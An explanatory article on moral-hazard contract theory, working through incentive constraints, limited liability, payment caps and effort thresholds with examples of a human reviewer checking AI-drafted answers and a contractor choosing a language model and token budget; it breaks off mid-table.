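# Paying for effort that cannot be seen: when a limited budget and random audits can sustain it

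## What is a hidden-effort contract, and what is the base success rate?

In a hidden-effort contract, one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, for work whose quality depends partly on care that the principal cannot see. The principal sees the result and has to tie pay to that, or to some other sign of what the agent did. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) finds this relationship between managers and their staff, clients and their lawyers, patients and doctors, and a company's board and its chief executive. Economists call the difficulty of paying for care that cannot be seen moral hazard, an old insurance term. In the textbook chapter *Moral Hazard*, Rasmusen (2005) suggests reading the term as a temptation for the agent, "a hazard to his morals".

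In a hidden-effort contract, both sides start with the same information. They know what effort costs and how much it helps, and the principal can work out how a self-interested agent will respond to any offer. The only thing the principal cannot see is what the agent does after signing. This problem, called moral hazard, differs from adverse selection, where the agent knows something before signing that the principal does not, such as how skilled the agent is.

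The modern theory starts with two papers. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees, 1999), which dates from 1975, treats choosing effort as choosing among probability distributions over results. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) derives the best contract when only the result is visible and shows when further information improves on it. *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Hart and Grossman, 1983) made the search for a contract manageable by finding the cheapest way to bring about each possible action. The principal can then pick the action whose benefit most exceeds that cost.

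### The order of events

Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, set out the timing that nearly all of this literature shares. The principal offers a contract that sets what the agent will receive for each possible result. The agent accepts or refuses. An agent who accepts then chooses whether to make the effort, which the principal cannot see. The principal then sees the result, which depends partly on chance, and pays the amount the contract sets for it.

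The contract depends heavily on the principal keeping the promise. Rasmusen assumes that a court will punish anyone who breaks the contract, but a court can enforce only terms it can check. In his example, no court could enforce a client's agreement to pay a barber $50 if the haircut is especially good and $10 otherwise. So both sides, and if necessary an outsider, must be able to verify the result.

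It also matters that the agent chooses effort before knowing whether luck will be good or bad, because an agent who already knew the work would succeed regardless would have no reason to make an effort.

### The running example

Software drafts an answer to a question, and a human reviewer checks the draft before it goes out. This is a simplified version of the set-up in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026), which studies people doing tasks such as data labelling with an AI assistant. It matters in practice because keeping reviewers alert costs more as the software errs less often, according to work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, summarised in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

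The draft is right with probability p. A reviewer who makes no effort passes it on unchanged, so p is also the probability that the finished answer is right when the reviewer does nothing. This is the base success rate. Making the effort costs the reviewer c = 1. A diligent reviewer finds an error, if there is one, with probability d = 0.8 and corrects it, and never spoils a right answer. An error that slips through costs the principal 1,000, in the same money in which effort costs 1. The answer is therefore right with probability p if the reviewer is idle, and with probability

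p + (1 − p)d

if the reviewer is diligent. The difference, Δ = (1 − p)d, is the effort gain. Yin and colleagues use the letter p for the software's error rate, the reverse of the usage here, and let effort vary continuously between 0 and 1. Laffont and Martimort have two effort levels, as in this example, and write π₀, Δπ and ψ for what are here p, Δ and c.

| Base success rate p | Right with effort | Effort gain Δ | Expected saving from effort (1,000 × Δ) |
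|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 400 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.008 | 8 |
| 0.999 | 0.9998 | 0.0008 | 0.80 |

Nothing about the reviewer changes from row to row. The effort gain shrinks only because there are fewer errors to find.

The idea applies well beyond software. A house whose owner never locks the door will still usually escape burglary in a given week, so an insurer who wants owners to lock up faces a high base success rate.

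Two simplifications in the example make the principal's problem look easier than it is. The first is keeping d at 0.8 in every row, which is probably generous because the mistakes left in a very good draft could well be the ones that are hard to spot. The second is that the principal eventually learns for free whether each answer was right. In practice somebody has to check, and Yin and colleagues point out that the cost of sampling and verifying comes on top of the pay.

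The base success rate also depends on what the reviewer can tell from the draft. Suppose four drafts in five look routine and are right 99% of the time, while the fifth looks doubtful and is right 54% of the time. The overall rate is still 0.90, but a reviewer who can tell the two sorts apart faces an effort gain of 0.008 on a routine draft and 0.368 on a doubtful one, and will treat them very differently. According to Wharton's summary, software with predictable weak spots is cheaper to oversee than software that is uniformly reliable. The running example assumes that all drafts look alike.

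### What the principal would pay if effort were visible

Suppose first that the principal can watch the reviewer work. The principal can then pay 1 for doing the review and nothing for skipping it, which economists call a forcing contract. This payment equals the cost of effort, c, so a risk-neutral reviewer, who cares only about average pay less the cost of effort, is just willing to accept. The review gains the principal 1,000 × Δ = 800(1 − p) on average, so it is worth paying for as long as p is at most 0.99875. In the last row of the table, the software is good enough that p exceeds this limit. The principal should then send out the draft unread even when effort is visible, and the lack of effort is not a failure of the contract.

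Hidden effort does not always cost more than this. If the result depended on effort alone, with no luck involved, the principal could pay for the result and get the same outcome as by watching. In the example, this means p = 0 and d = 1, so that an answer is right exactly when the reviewer has done the work. Holmström's lecture covers a second case, in which some results can occur only if the agent has slacked and the principal can punish those results hard enough. If a diligent reviewer caught every error, a wrong answer would prove that the reviewer had slacked. At d = 0.8 it doesn't, because careful reviewers miss one error in five.

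A wrong answer is still evidence of idleness. At p = 0.9, it is five times as likely from an idle reviewer (10%) as from a diligent one (2%). But the principal nearly always sees right answers, which are hardly evidence at all, since the idle reviewer gives one 90% of the time and the diligent one 98%.

### The constraints on a contract when effort is hidden

Let w₁ be the reviewer's pay when the answer proves right and w₀ the pay when it proves wrong. The incentive constraint is the condition that effort leaves the agent at least as well off as idleness:

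(p + Δ)w₁ + (1 − p − Δ)w₀ − c ≥ pw₁ + (1 − p)w₀, which simplifies to Δ(w₁ − w₀) ≥ c.

An agent makes the effort only if the bonus for a right answer, multiplied by how much effort raises the chance of one, at least covers the cost of effort. At p = 0.9, a bonus of 5 raises the diligent reviewer's average pay by only 0.40, against an effort cost of 1, so the reviewer passes the draft on unread. A bonus of 20 raises it by 1.60, and the reviewer does the work. If the gain exactly equals the cost, the agent is indifferent. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, follow the usual convention that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, because a tiny change in pay would break the tie anyway.

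Raising w₁ and w₀ by the same amount, such as 10, does not make the reviewer more careful, because the gap between the two payments stays the same.

The participation constraint is the condition that the agent does at least as well by accepting and working as by refusing:

(p + Δ)w₁ + (1 − p − Δ)w₀ − c ≥ 0.

The zero stands for whatever the agent would get elsewhere. Rasmusen counts leisure, work at home and other jobs, so the right-hand side should be positive for a reviewer with good alternatives.

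Limited liability is the rule that the principal can pay the agent nothing but cannot fine the agent:

w₁ ≥ 0 and w₀ ≥ 0.

With a risk-neutral agent, the whole difficulty comes from the principal's inability to impose fines. Suppose that fines were possible, and that at p = 0.9 the principal paid the reviewer a flat 21 per answer on condition that the reviewer paid back 1,000 for every error that got through. A diligent reviewer would owe 20 on average and spend 1 on effort, and so break even. An idle one would owe 100 on average and lose 79. The reviewer would accept and do the work, and after fines the principal would pay 1 on average, the same as when effort is visible. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) calls this kind of arrangement "selling the project to the agent" and describes it as trivial but unrealistic, since the principal normally has more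 money and is better placed to carry the risk. A reviewer earning 21 an answer is unlikely to have 1,000 to hand over. Laffont and Martimort show that much smaller fines would also work, but a reviewer with no money could not pay those either.

A second way to rule out this solution is to assume the agent is risk averse, so that the principal has to compensate the agent for uncertain pay. Much of the older economics literature, including Holmstrom's 1979 paper, makes this assumption. The running example instead keeps the reviewer risk neutral and forbids fines, so every quantity is an average that can be worked out by hand.

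With limited liability, the participation constraint holds automatically, at least when refusing the contract is worth zero. An agent who accepts and idles gets at least zero, so if working is at least as good as idling, it is also at least as good as refusing.

What the agent receives on average beyond the cost of effort is the rent:

rent = (p + Δ)w₁ + (1 − p − Δ)w₀ − c.

With the bonus of 20 and no other pay, the reviewer at p = 0.9 collects 19.60 on average for an effort that costs 1. The principal would have paid 1 if the effort had been visible, so the reviewer's rent is 18.60. A smaller bonus would also induce effort, but the incentive constraint sets a minimum rent for any given contract. A working agent must do at least as well as an idle one, who collects pw₁ + (1 − p)w₀ on average, or 18 with the bonus of 20. The base success rate, p, is the rate at which an agent who does nothing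 collects the bonus anyway. If p were zero, the idle reviewer would get nothing, and a bonus of 1.25 paid on the 80% of answers that the diligent reviewer gets right would average exactly 1, leaving no rent.

### Three meanings of "budget"

Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2025) observe in *Budget-Feasible Contracts* that most results on contracts with many agents assume the principal has unlimited money, an assumption they call "often unrealistic". But a budget can be limited in different ways, and a contract can satisfy one kind of limit while breaking another.

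The payment cap, M, is the largest single payment the principal can make. Holmstrom put limits on individual payments into his model in 1979, with the agent's wealth as the lower limit and the principal's wealth plus the proceeds of the work as the upper one. He did this for mathematical as well as practical reasons. Without these limits there may be no best contract, because the principal can always do slightly better by making some payment more extreme.

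The expected budget, B, is the most the principal can spend on average on pay and audits together. An expected budget of 1 per task allows a payment of 50 on one task in fifty, because this averages 1 per task. A payment cap of 40 would rule it out.

Actual spending can also exceed a budget that holds only on average. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), a survey, describes models with a stricter rule, under which total payments to a group of agents cannot exceed the budget. In *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026), the remaining budget shrinks after each task by an amount that depends on the outcome. Larger, rarer payments make the total bill vary more around its average. Take 1,000 independent tasks at p = 0.9 with a diligent reviewer and a bonus of 20 for each right answer. The expected bill is 19,600, and the actual bill will typically be within about 90 of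 it. If the principal instead pays 1,000 on a random 2% of right answers, the reviewer's average pay and incentive stay the same, but the typical deviation rises to about 4,400. A principal with exactly 19,600 could usually manage the small frequent bonuses, because any shortfall would be small, but would quite often default on the large rare ones.

The third limit is on the number of audits, meaning checks of the reviewer's work on tasks whose right answer the principal already knows. Money doesn't always lift this limit. Such tasks can come from the software's past mistakes that earlier reviewers caught and corrected, but Yin and colleagues note that the principal needs a stock of these errors and cannot easily produce more on demand. At a base success rate of 0.99, 10,000 past drafts contain about 100 errors, and diligent reviewers would have found about 80 of them.

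## When can any finite payment induce effort above zero?

Leave those limits aside for now, and let the principal make any finite payment. The reviewer's incentive constraint was Δ(w₁ − w₀) ≥ c. Paying for a wrong answer only narrows the gap between the two payments, so the principal sets w₀ to zero. The smallest bonus that gets the reviewer to check the draft is then

c/Δ = 1/[0.8(1 − p)] = 1.25/(1 − p).

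This comes to 2.5 at a base success rate of 0.5, 12.5 at 0.9, 125 at 0.99 and 1,250 at 0.999. A finite bonus is enough whenever Δ is above zero. In the running example, Δ is zero only if the software never errs (p = 1) or the reviewer never finds an error (d = 0). Effort then has no effect on the results, so even an expected bonus of a million for right answers gives the reviewer no reason to work.

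Δ can also be negative. The running example assumes that a diligent reviewer never spoils a right answer. If the reviewer instead makes 5% of right answers wrong, the effort gain falls to 0.8(1 − p) − 0.05p. At p = 0.9 this is 0.035, and the necessary bonus rises from 12.5 to about 28.6. Above a base success rate of about 0.94, reviewing does more harm than good, and no bonus for right answers will induce it. A large enough bonus for wrong answers would induce it. At p = 0.95, reviewing makes a wrong answer more likely by 0.0075, so a payment of about 133 for each wrong answer would cover the reviewer's cost. A sensible principal would not offer this, and the reviewer could earn more by spoiling drafts on purpose. Still, the example shows that pay tied to results can in principle induce any action that changes the results, in either direction.

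Splitting a bonus raises the total needed to induce effort. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) restates Holmström's 1982 model of teams, in which each agent weighs the cost of a little more effort against only its own share of the extra return. If one of ten reviewers checks each draft but all ten split every bonus equally, the total bonus at p = 0.9 has to be 125 for the checker to receive 12.5.

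### Effort that can take any value

Reviewers can usually do a bit of checking, so two effort levels are too few. Let e be the amount of effort, s(e) the probability of a right answer and c(e) the cost of effort. An agent with a bonus b for success gets b·s(e) − c(e) on average. Some effort e beats none if b[s(e) − s(0)] is larger than c(e) − c(0). The threshold bonus is therefore the smallest value of

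[c(e) − c(0)] / [s(e) − s(0)]

over all the effort levels that raise the probability of success. With a smaller bonus the agent does nothing, and with a larger one at least some effort pays. The threshold is finite as long as one level of effort, however high, improves the results. With only two effort levels the expression reduces to c/Δ.

Economists usually assume that effort has diminishing returns (s is concave) and that each further unit costs at least as much as the last (c is convex). Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, for example, set out the standard model with an effort cost that is increasing and strictly convex. The first unit of effort then has the lowest ratio of cost to added probability of success, so the threshold is that ratio, c′(0)/s′(0). If the first unit costs nothing (c′(0) = 0) but raises the probability of success (s′(0) > 0), the threshold is zero and any bonus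 induces some effort.

Suppose the reviewer can choose any effort e from 0 to 1, with a 0.8e chance of finding an error and a cost of e², so that full effort still costs 1. At p = 0.9, the effort gain is 0.08e, and the reviewer's best choice is e = 0.04b, up to the maximum of 1. A bonus of 5 now induces an effort of 0.2, whereas it induced none when the reviewer could choose only full effort or no effort.

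Full effort, however, now takes a bonus of 25, twice as much as before. If the bonus is 12.5, a reviewer who can work half as hard for a quarter of the cost will do that instead.

The claim that any bonus induces some effort depends heavily on the marginal cost of effort at zero. Strict convexity isn't enough. A cost of e + e² is also strictly convex, but its marginal cost at zero is 1, and at p = 0.9 the threshold is again 12.5. An employer would find it hard to tell the two cost curves apart by watching people who are already working, because the difference that matters is at zero effort.

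### Why effort can jump from zero

The reviewer must spend time opening the draft, finding the source documents and reading the question before finding any errors. Suppose that this costs 0.09 and that effort e costs a further e², as before, so any positive effort costs 0.09 + e² in total. The ratio of this cost to the increase in the chance of earning the bonus is lowest at e = 0.3, where it equals 0.18/0.024 = 7.5. A bonus below 7.5 therefore induces no effort, and at 7.5 effort jumps from zero to 0.3.

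| Bonus at p = 0.9 | Effort if cost is e² | Effort if cost is 0.09 + e² | Effort if cost is e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 12.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because of the starting cost, a popular shortcut can mislead a principal. Dütting and colleagues describe this "first-order approach", which requires the agent's effort to be only the best among nearby choices, rather than the best overall. At a bonus of 5, an effort of 0.2 passes this test, because working slightly more or slightly less would leave the reviewer worse off. But that effort costs the reviewer 0.13 and earns an extra 0.08 on average, so the reviewer would rather do nothing. The shortcut is safe only under extra conditions on how effort affects results, and a principal who relies on it here will wrongly expect the reviewer to do some checking.

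Effort can also jump without any starting cost, if the first bit of work achieves nothing. This is quite likely when the work is gathering information. In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under fairly mild-looking assumptions, a small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. In *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, Chade and Schlee (2001) work out when this holds. If information is useful at all but its marginal value starts at zero, that marginal value must rise over some range. As a result, people buy either no information or a substantial amount.

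Information is only useful if it changes what somebody does. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains that when there are finitely many actions, each is best for a range of beliefs. Someone whose belief is well inside one of those ranges will do the same thing after a weak hint as before it, so the hint has no value.

To see how this affects pay, suppose instead that every question the reviewer checks has a yes or no answer. The software's answer is right with probability p, and the reviewer can form an independent opinion that is right with probability q, which is 0.5 without effort. When the two disagree, the reviewer should overrule the software only if q is greater than p, so the final answer is right with probability p or q, whichever is larger. Effort therefore makes the final answer more accurate only if it raises q above p.

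Suppose accuracy q costs the reviewer 4(q − 0.5)², so that the marginal cost of effort starts at zero and perfect accuracy costs 1. At p = 0.6, the threshold bonus is 1.6, and at this bonus the reviewer's accuracy jumps from 0.5 to 0.7. At p = 0.9, the threshold is 10, and accuracy jumps from 0.5 to 1. It is only at p = 0.5 that any bonus, however small, induces some effort, because the reviewer has no reason to prefer the software's answer to its opposite and even a weak hint can change the choice. This matches one of the exceptions that Chade and Schlee identify, in which two actions are equally good before any information arrives.

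The running example falls under another exception. A quick look at a draft usually turns up nothing, but any error it does find proves that the draft was wrong. Chade and Schlee give an example of the same form, in which a signal can appear in only one of two states of the world, so seeing it reveals the state, however rarely it appears. Even a little effort of this kind is worth something. Whether a small bonus will help therefore depends partly on whether a quick check sometimes produces proof or only ever produces a vague suspicion. Checking a calculation or a citation is more likely to produce proof than judging whether an argument is sound.

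Whitmeyer points out that whether the first bit of information has zero value also depends on how one measures information. He measures it by how far it moves beliefs on average, and lets the decision maker choose the most useful information of any given amount. The first bit then always has a positive value. If the decision maker instead gets the least useful information of each amount, the first bit is almost always worthless. A small amount of information can be a weak hint every time or a strong hint once in a while, and only the strong hint changes decisions.

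A reviewer with many drafts can do the same thing by reading one draft in ten properly and passing the rest. In the yes-or-no example at p = 0.6, reading a tenth of the drafts with accuracy 0.7 costs 0.016 per draft on average and adds 0.01 to the success rate, so the ratio of cost to gain is still 1.6. The reviewer can avoid wasting effort this way, but the principal still has to pay the threshold bonus to get any effort.

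Some agents are so confident at the outset that the threshold is out of reach. In one example in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023), an expert can exert effort to learn which of two states is true and receives a reward for guessing correctly. If one state is likely enough at the start, no contract in the example gets the expert to learn anything, because guessing that state immediately pays better. Rewards in the example are capped. Without the cap, the principal could raise the reward for correctly guessing the unlikely state until learning was worth the effort.

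### An agent that chooses a language model and a token budget

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, apply the theory to an agent who uses a language model to answer questions for the principal. The agent privately chooses which model to run and how many tokens to use. Tokens are the small pieces of text a model generates, and the agent pays for each one. The principal sees only how accurate the answers are, and pays the agent a share α of what that accuracy is worth.

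With x tokens, a model reaches an accuracy, in percent, of

M(1 − e^(−kx)).

Here M is the model's accuracy ceiling, not the payment cap, and k is how quickly extra tokens bring the model towards that ceiling. Each token costs c, where one unit is the value to the principal of one percentage point of accuracy. The agent chooses the number of tokens x to maximize αM(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx.

The first token adds Mk points of accuracy per token, of which the agent receives the share α. So the agent starts spending only if αMk is greater than c, or in other words if the share is above the activation threshold

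τ = c/(Mk).

The threshold τ is again c′(0)/s′(0), with a share in place of a bonus. Above it, the agent adds tokens until the next one would cost more than it brings in, at x = (1/k) ln(α/τ). Spending rises continuously from zero as the share α passes τ.

Sreenivas and Larson fit the curve to several small open-weight models. For Llama-3.2-1B on a set of mathematics problems, the ceiling M is 50 and k is 0.00529. With their token cost of 0.005, τ is about 0.019, so a 2% share is enough to induce some effort from the agent.

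This is too optimistic for models that reason before answering, as Sreenivas and Larson recognise, because the first tokens yield no accuracy at all. Let b be the number of these burn-in tokens. The agent has to pay cb before getting any return, and this works like the reviewer's starting cost. The share at which the agent breaks even is τ multiplied by a factor z, where z is the solution above 1 of

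z − 1 − ln z = kb.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the fitted burn-in is 134 tokens, which makes z about 2.7 and raises the threshold share from 0.019 to 0.051. At this threshold, the agent jumps from using no tokens to using about 320, of which the first 134 produce nothing. A longer burn-in increases both the threshold and the jump.

The choice of model adds another threshold. If the cheaper model has the lower activation threshold, the agent does nothing at very low shares and uses the cheaper model at somewhat higher ones, including some at which the more capable model would also be profitable. The agent changes models only above a switching threshold θ, where the number of tokens also jumps. If the more capable model has the lower activation threshold, the agent never uses the cheaper one. When the alternative is the larger Llama-3.2-3B, at four times the token cost, the agent could break even on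 the larger model from a share of about 0.15, but Sreenivas and Larson estimate that it switches only at 0.367. In this example, a principal who offers a share between 0.05 and 0.367 gets effort, but from the weaker model.

The model has no base success rate, so an agent who spends no tokens gets no answers right and earns nothing. If accuracy instead starts at q₀ and climbs towards the same ceiling M at the same speed, the first token adds only (M − q₀)k because, as with the reviewer, the agent has less left to improve. The activation threshold then becomes c/[(M − q₀)k]. With a ceiling of 50, a starting accuracy of 25 doubles the threshold, and the threshold grows without limit as the starting accuracy approaches 50.

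### The general condition

The thresholds so far concern effort above zero. A principal may instead want a particular action, such as a thorough review or the use of a particular model, and the agent must then prefer that action to every other. *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (Hermalin and Katz, 1991), which is mainly about contract renegotiation, gives the exact condition. A principal can induce an action unless the agent could choose at random among the other actions, with fixed probabilities, and produce the same distribution of results at a lower average cost to the agent.

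Such a mixture rules the action out because it gives the same distribution of results, and so the same distribution of pay under any contract, for less effort. At least one action in the mixture must therefore be better for the agent than the one the principal wants.

It is harder to prove that nothing else can rule out an action. Dütting and colleagues do so by writing the search for a contract as a linear programme, with one inequality for each action the agent might prefer. If no payments satisfy all the inequalities, linear programming duality gives a set of weights on the other actions. The mixture with those weights produces every result at least as often as the action the principal wants, and it costs less. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the mixture must produce every result exactly as often, and it is therefore the mixture in the condition.

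Here is an example that fails. At p = 0.9, let the reviewer choose among three actions:

| Action | Cost | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the draft unread | 0 | 90% |
| Skim | 0.7 | 94% |
| Review fully | 1 | 98% |

A reviewer who tosses a coin between passing and reviewing fully is also right 94% of the time, at an average effort cost of 0.5 instead of 0.7. So no contract can get the reviewer to skim. The bonus would have to be at least 0.7/0.04 = 17.5 to make skimming better than passing, but at most 0.3/0.04 = 7.5 to make it better than a full review. If skimming cost 0.4 instead, any bonus between 10 and 15 would work.

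The effort levels that the reviewer skipped earlier fail for the same reason. With a starting cost of 0.09, an effort of 0.1 costs 0.10 and adds 0.008 to the probability of success. On average, an effort of 0.3 on one draft in three adds the same amount but costs only 0.06. This is why effort jumps from zero to 0.3.

An action can also be impossible to induce because it leaves the results unchanged. Suppose the principal wants the reviewer to write up the reasons for each decision, and the write-up takes effort but makes no answer more likely to be right. The reviewer can then get the same results with less effort by skipping it, so bonuses for right answers will never produce the write-up. The principal has to pay for the document itself, or observe something else that depends on it. Observing more could also help with skimming. A log of which drafts the reviewer opened, and for how long,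 would give the principal more than two possible results to tie pay to, and skimming might then leave a record that no mixture of passing and full review could match. Extra observation can therefore make it possible to induce an action that no increase in pay would induce.

The condition does not restrict the form of the contract, so it allows payments for wrong answers. Dütting and colleagues also give a stricter version for contracts in which pay never falls as the result gets better. The principal can then induce an action only if no cheaper mixture of actions gives results that are at least as good, whereas the condition above rules out only cheaper mixtures that give exactly the same results. The reviewer who spoils 5% of right answers fails this stricter test at p = 0.95, because passing the draft unread is cheaper and gives better results.

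### Why a ban on fines does not matter here

Limited liability made the first section's contracts much more expensive, but it doesn't rule out any action. Raising every payment by the same amount leaves the agent's incentives unchanged.

Under the first section's contract with fines, the reviewer in effect received 21 for a right answer and lost 979 for a wrong one. Adding 979 to both payments removes the fines, so the contract pays 1,000 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Working is still better than idling by 79. The same step turns any contract with finite fines into one without fines that induces the same action, and it makes the agent more willing to accept. Sreenivas and Larson similarly find that under limited liability a contract with a fixed payment is equivalent to one with a share alone.

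With fines, the reviewer's diligence cost the principal 1 per answer on average. The new contract costs 980, and even a bonus of 12.5 would cost 12.25 on average. Limited liability therefore affects how much the principal has to pay to induce an action, but not whether the principal can induce it. A cap on the size of payments can make an action impossible to induce. For example, a principal who can pay at most 10 cannot induce a review that takes a bonus of 12.5.

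### What a principal can induce and what is worth inducing

Hart and Grossman keep these two questions apart by finding the cheapest contract for each action before comparing the actions. Doing nothing is always one of the actions to compare, because a contract that pays zero induces it.

In the running example, a finite bonus induces a review at every base success rate p below 1. At p = 0.99 the bonus is 125, and the principal pays it on 99.8% of answers, or 124.75 on average. The review saves the principal only 8 on average, so the principal would lose heavily by inducing it, even though the reviewer's effort costs only 1. At p = 0.9 the principal pays an average of 12.25 and saves 80, so the review is clearly worth paying for. The average payment equals the average saving at p of about 0.96.

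The principal should therefore stop paying for reviews well before 0.99875, the limit when effort is visible. Between 0.96 and 0.99875, the review is worth more than it costs the reviewer, but the principal loses money by paying a bonus for right answers to get it.

Sreenivas and Larson's basic model, with a single language model and no burn-in, has no such gap. If τ is below 1, the first token is worth more than it costs, and some share below 100% gets the agent to work and leaves the principal a profit. The difference is that an idle agent in their model earns nothing, while an idle reviewer at p = 0.99 collects the bonus 99% of the time.

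The principal still doesn't buy the efficient amount of effort. Sreenivas and Larson show that the best share for the principal is √τ. For Llama-3.2-1B, leaving out the burn-in, that is about 0.14, seven times the activation threshold. A larger share would buy more accuracy, but the principal would also have to pay it on the accuracy the agent was already providing. It follows from their formula for x that at the share √τ the agent uses exactly half the tokens that would be best for the two parties together, about 375 instead of 750. Because returns diminish, accuracy falls by much less than half, from about 49% to about 43%.

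## How large must the budget be when the agent cannot be fined?

If the principal could fine the reviewer, the budget would only have to cover the cost of effort. The first section's contract, which charged the reviewer 1,000 for every error, brought the principal's average payment down to 1. Laffont and Martimort show that the smallest fine that does the same is cp/Δ. At p = 0.9, the principal pays 1.25 for a right answer and collects 11.25 for a wrong one. The difference of 12.5 is just enough to make the review worthwhile, and a diligent reviewer earns 0.98 × 1.25 − 0.02 × 11.25 = 1 on average.

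A risk-averse reviewer would want extra pay for the risk of an unlucky fine. Mirrlees found conditions under which this extra cost nearly disappears, provided the punishments are very severe and very rare. Suppose output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 if the agent works and on 0 if the agent idles. The principal pays a flat wage and punishes only output below −3. An idle agent's output falls below −3 about once in 740 times, and a working agent's about once in 31,600. If working takes 1 unit of effort, the punishment must be as bad for the agent as 759 units of effort, but the working agent's expected loss is only 0.024 units. If the principal punishes only output below −5, the punishment must be 3.5 million units, and the expected loss falls to about 0.0035. The principal raises the flat wage to cover this loss and pays little more than if effort were visible.

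Mirrlees's example used a lognormal distribution. *The Mirrlees-Problem Revisited* (Müller, 1997) extended the result to any distribution that meets two conditions, one of which is that very low output reliably indicates shirking. The normal, gamma and Weibull distributions meet both.

The scheme needs an agent who can lose 3.5 million, which is reason enough not to use it for a reviewer. Even with a rich reviewer, it would work poorly for checking answers. Let L be how many times likelier an idle agent is than a working one to produce the punished result. Under the smallest punishment that deters idling, a working agent loses c/(L − 1) on average. With the bell curve, the principal can make L as large as it likes by punishing only more extreme results. With one answer that is either right or wrong, only a wrong answer is worth punishing, and L is 5 however large the fine, so the diligent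 reviewer's expected loss is at least 0.25. Kadan and Swinkels (2004), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, assume a limit on how strongly any result can count against the agent, which rules out Mirrlees's scheme in their model.

### The cheapest bonus for a single answer

Without fines, the principal does best to pay the threshold bonus, c/Δ, for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A diligent reviewer earns the bonus with probability p + Δ, so the lowest average pay that induces a review is

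c(p + Δ)/Δ = c + cp/Δ.

The first term is the cost of effort and the second is the rent. At p = 0.9, the bonus is 12.5, and the average pay of 12.25 includes a rent of 11.25.

A principal therefore needs both a payment cap M of at least 12.5 and an expected budget B of at least 12.25 per answer.

The principal can pay less on average if the reviewer has some money to lose. Laffont and Martimort show that if the agent can lose up to ℓ, the rent is cp/Δ − ℓ, or zero once ℓ exceeds cp/Δ. If the reviewer can lose 5, the principal pays 7.5 for a right answer and collects 5 for a wrong one. The difference is still 12.5, but average pay falls from 12.25 to 7.25. Until the rent reaches zero, each unit the reviewer can lose saves the principal one unit per answer, so even a modest deposit would be worth asking for.

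### The smallest cap when there are more than two results

Many principals see more than whether the work is right or wrong. In *Delegated Classification*, Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023) consider a client who pays a provider to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, such as patients a hospital should or shouldn't admit. More training examples make the classifier more accurate, but the provider pays for them and the client can't see how many were used. The client tests the classifier on cases kept aside and pays according to how many it gets right. Saig and colleagues look for the contract with the smallest maximum payment, which they call the budget and which corresponds to the payment cap M here.

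Let f₁(x) be the probability of result x if the agent makes the effort and f₀(x) its probability if the agent doesn't, and let w(x) be the payment for result x, between 0 and M. The incentive constraint is that the sum of w(x)[f₁(x) − f₀(x)] over all the results is at least c. Some results are likelier with effort, and for these the bracket is positive. A payment for any other result adds nothing to the incentive or reduces it. The sum is therefore largest when the principal pays M for every result that effort makes likelier and nothing for the rest. It then equals M × D, where

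D = the sum of f₁(x) − f₀(x) over the results with f₁(x) > f₀(x).

D is the total variation distance between the two distributions of results. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences |f₁(x) − f₀(x)|, and it is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same result. No contract within the cap can give an incentive larger than M × D, and one contract gives exactly that much. The principal can therefore induce effort if, and only if,

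M ≥ c/D.

This argument applies to an agent with two effort levels. For a single answer at p = 0.9, D equals Δ, which is 0.08, and the smallest cap is again 12.5.

Saig and colleagues connect this to statistical testing. A client who decides whether to pay is in effect testing whether the provider worked, and can err by paying a provider who shirked or by refusing to pay one who worked. The Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that the probabilities of these two errors add up to at least 1 − D. In the running example, the principal pays 90% of idle reviewers and refuses to pay 2% of diligent ones. These add up to 0.92, which is 1 − 0.08.

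When the agent has several cheaper options, the smallest cap also depends on mixtures of them. It follows from Saig and colleagues' linear programme that the smallest cap is the largest ratio, across all mixtures, of the cost the agent would save by switching to the mixture to the total variation distance between its results and those of the action the principal wants. If some mixture produces the same results at a lower cost, the distance is zero and no cap is large enough, which is the condition of Hermalin and Katz from the previous section.

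### Why the cheapest contract pays the cap or nothing

A principal whose cap is above the minimum has a choice of contracts. One of Saig and colleagues' examples has 15 test cases. A careful provider gets each case right with probability 0.8, and a careless one with probability 0.5. Careful work costs 1. A score of 12 is 18 times as likely from a careful provider as from a careless one, and a score of 14 is 288 times as likely. These multiples are the results' likelihood ratios, f₁(x)/f₀(x).

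Suppose any contract pays something for a score of 12 and less than the cap for a score of 14. If the client cuts the payment for 12 by 0.10 and raises the payment for 14 by 0.19, the careful provider's average pay stays the same, because 14 comes up about half as often as 12. The careless provider loses about 0.0013 on average, because they sometimes score 12 but almost never 14. This slightly strengthens the incentive to work at no cost to the client, who can then lower the payments a little and still give the provider enough reason to work.

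The client can keep doing this until the payment for 14 reaches the cap or the payment for 12 reaches zero. The same goes for any other pair of scores. The cheapest contract therefore pays M for every result with a likelihood ratio above some cutoff and nothing for results below it, with perhaps a partial payment for a result exactly at the cutoff. In this example a higher score always has a higher likelihood ratio, so the cutoff is a pass mark.

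| Scores the client pays for | Payment needed | Chance that a careful provider earns it | Careful provider's average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
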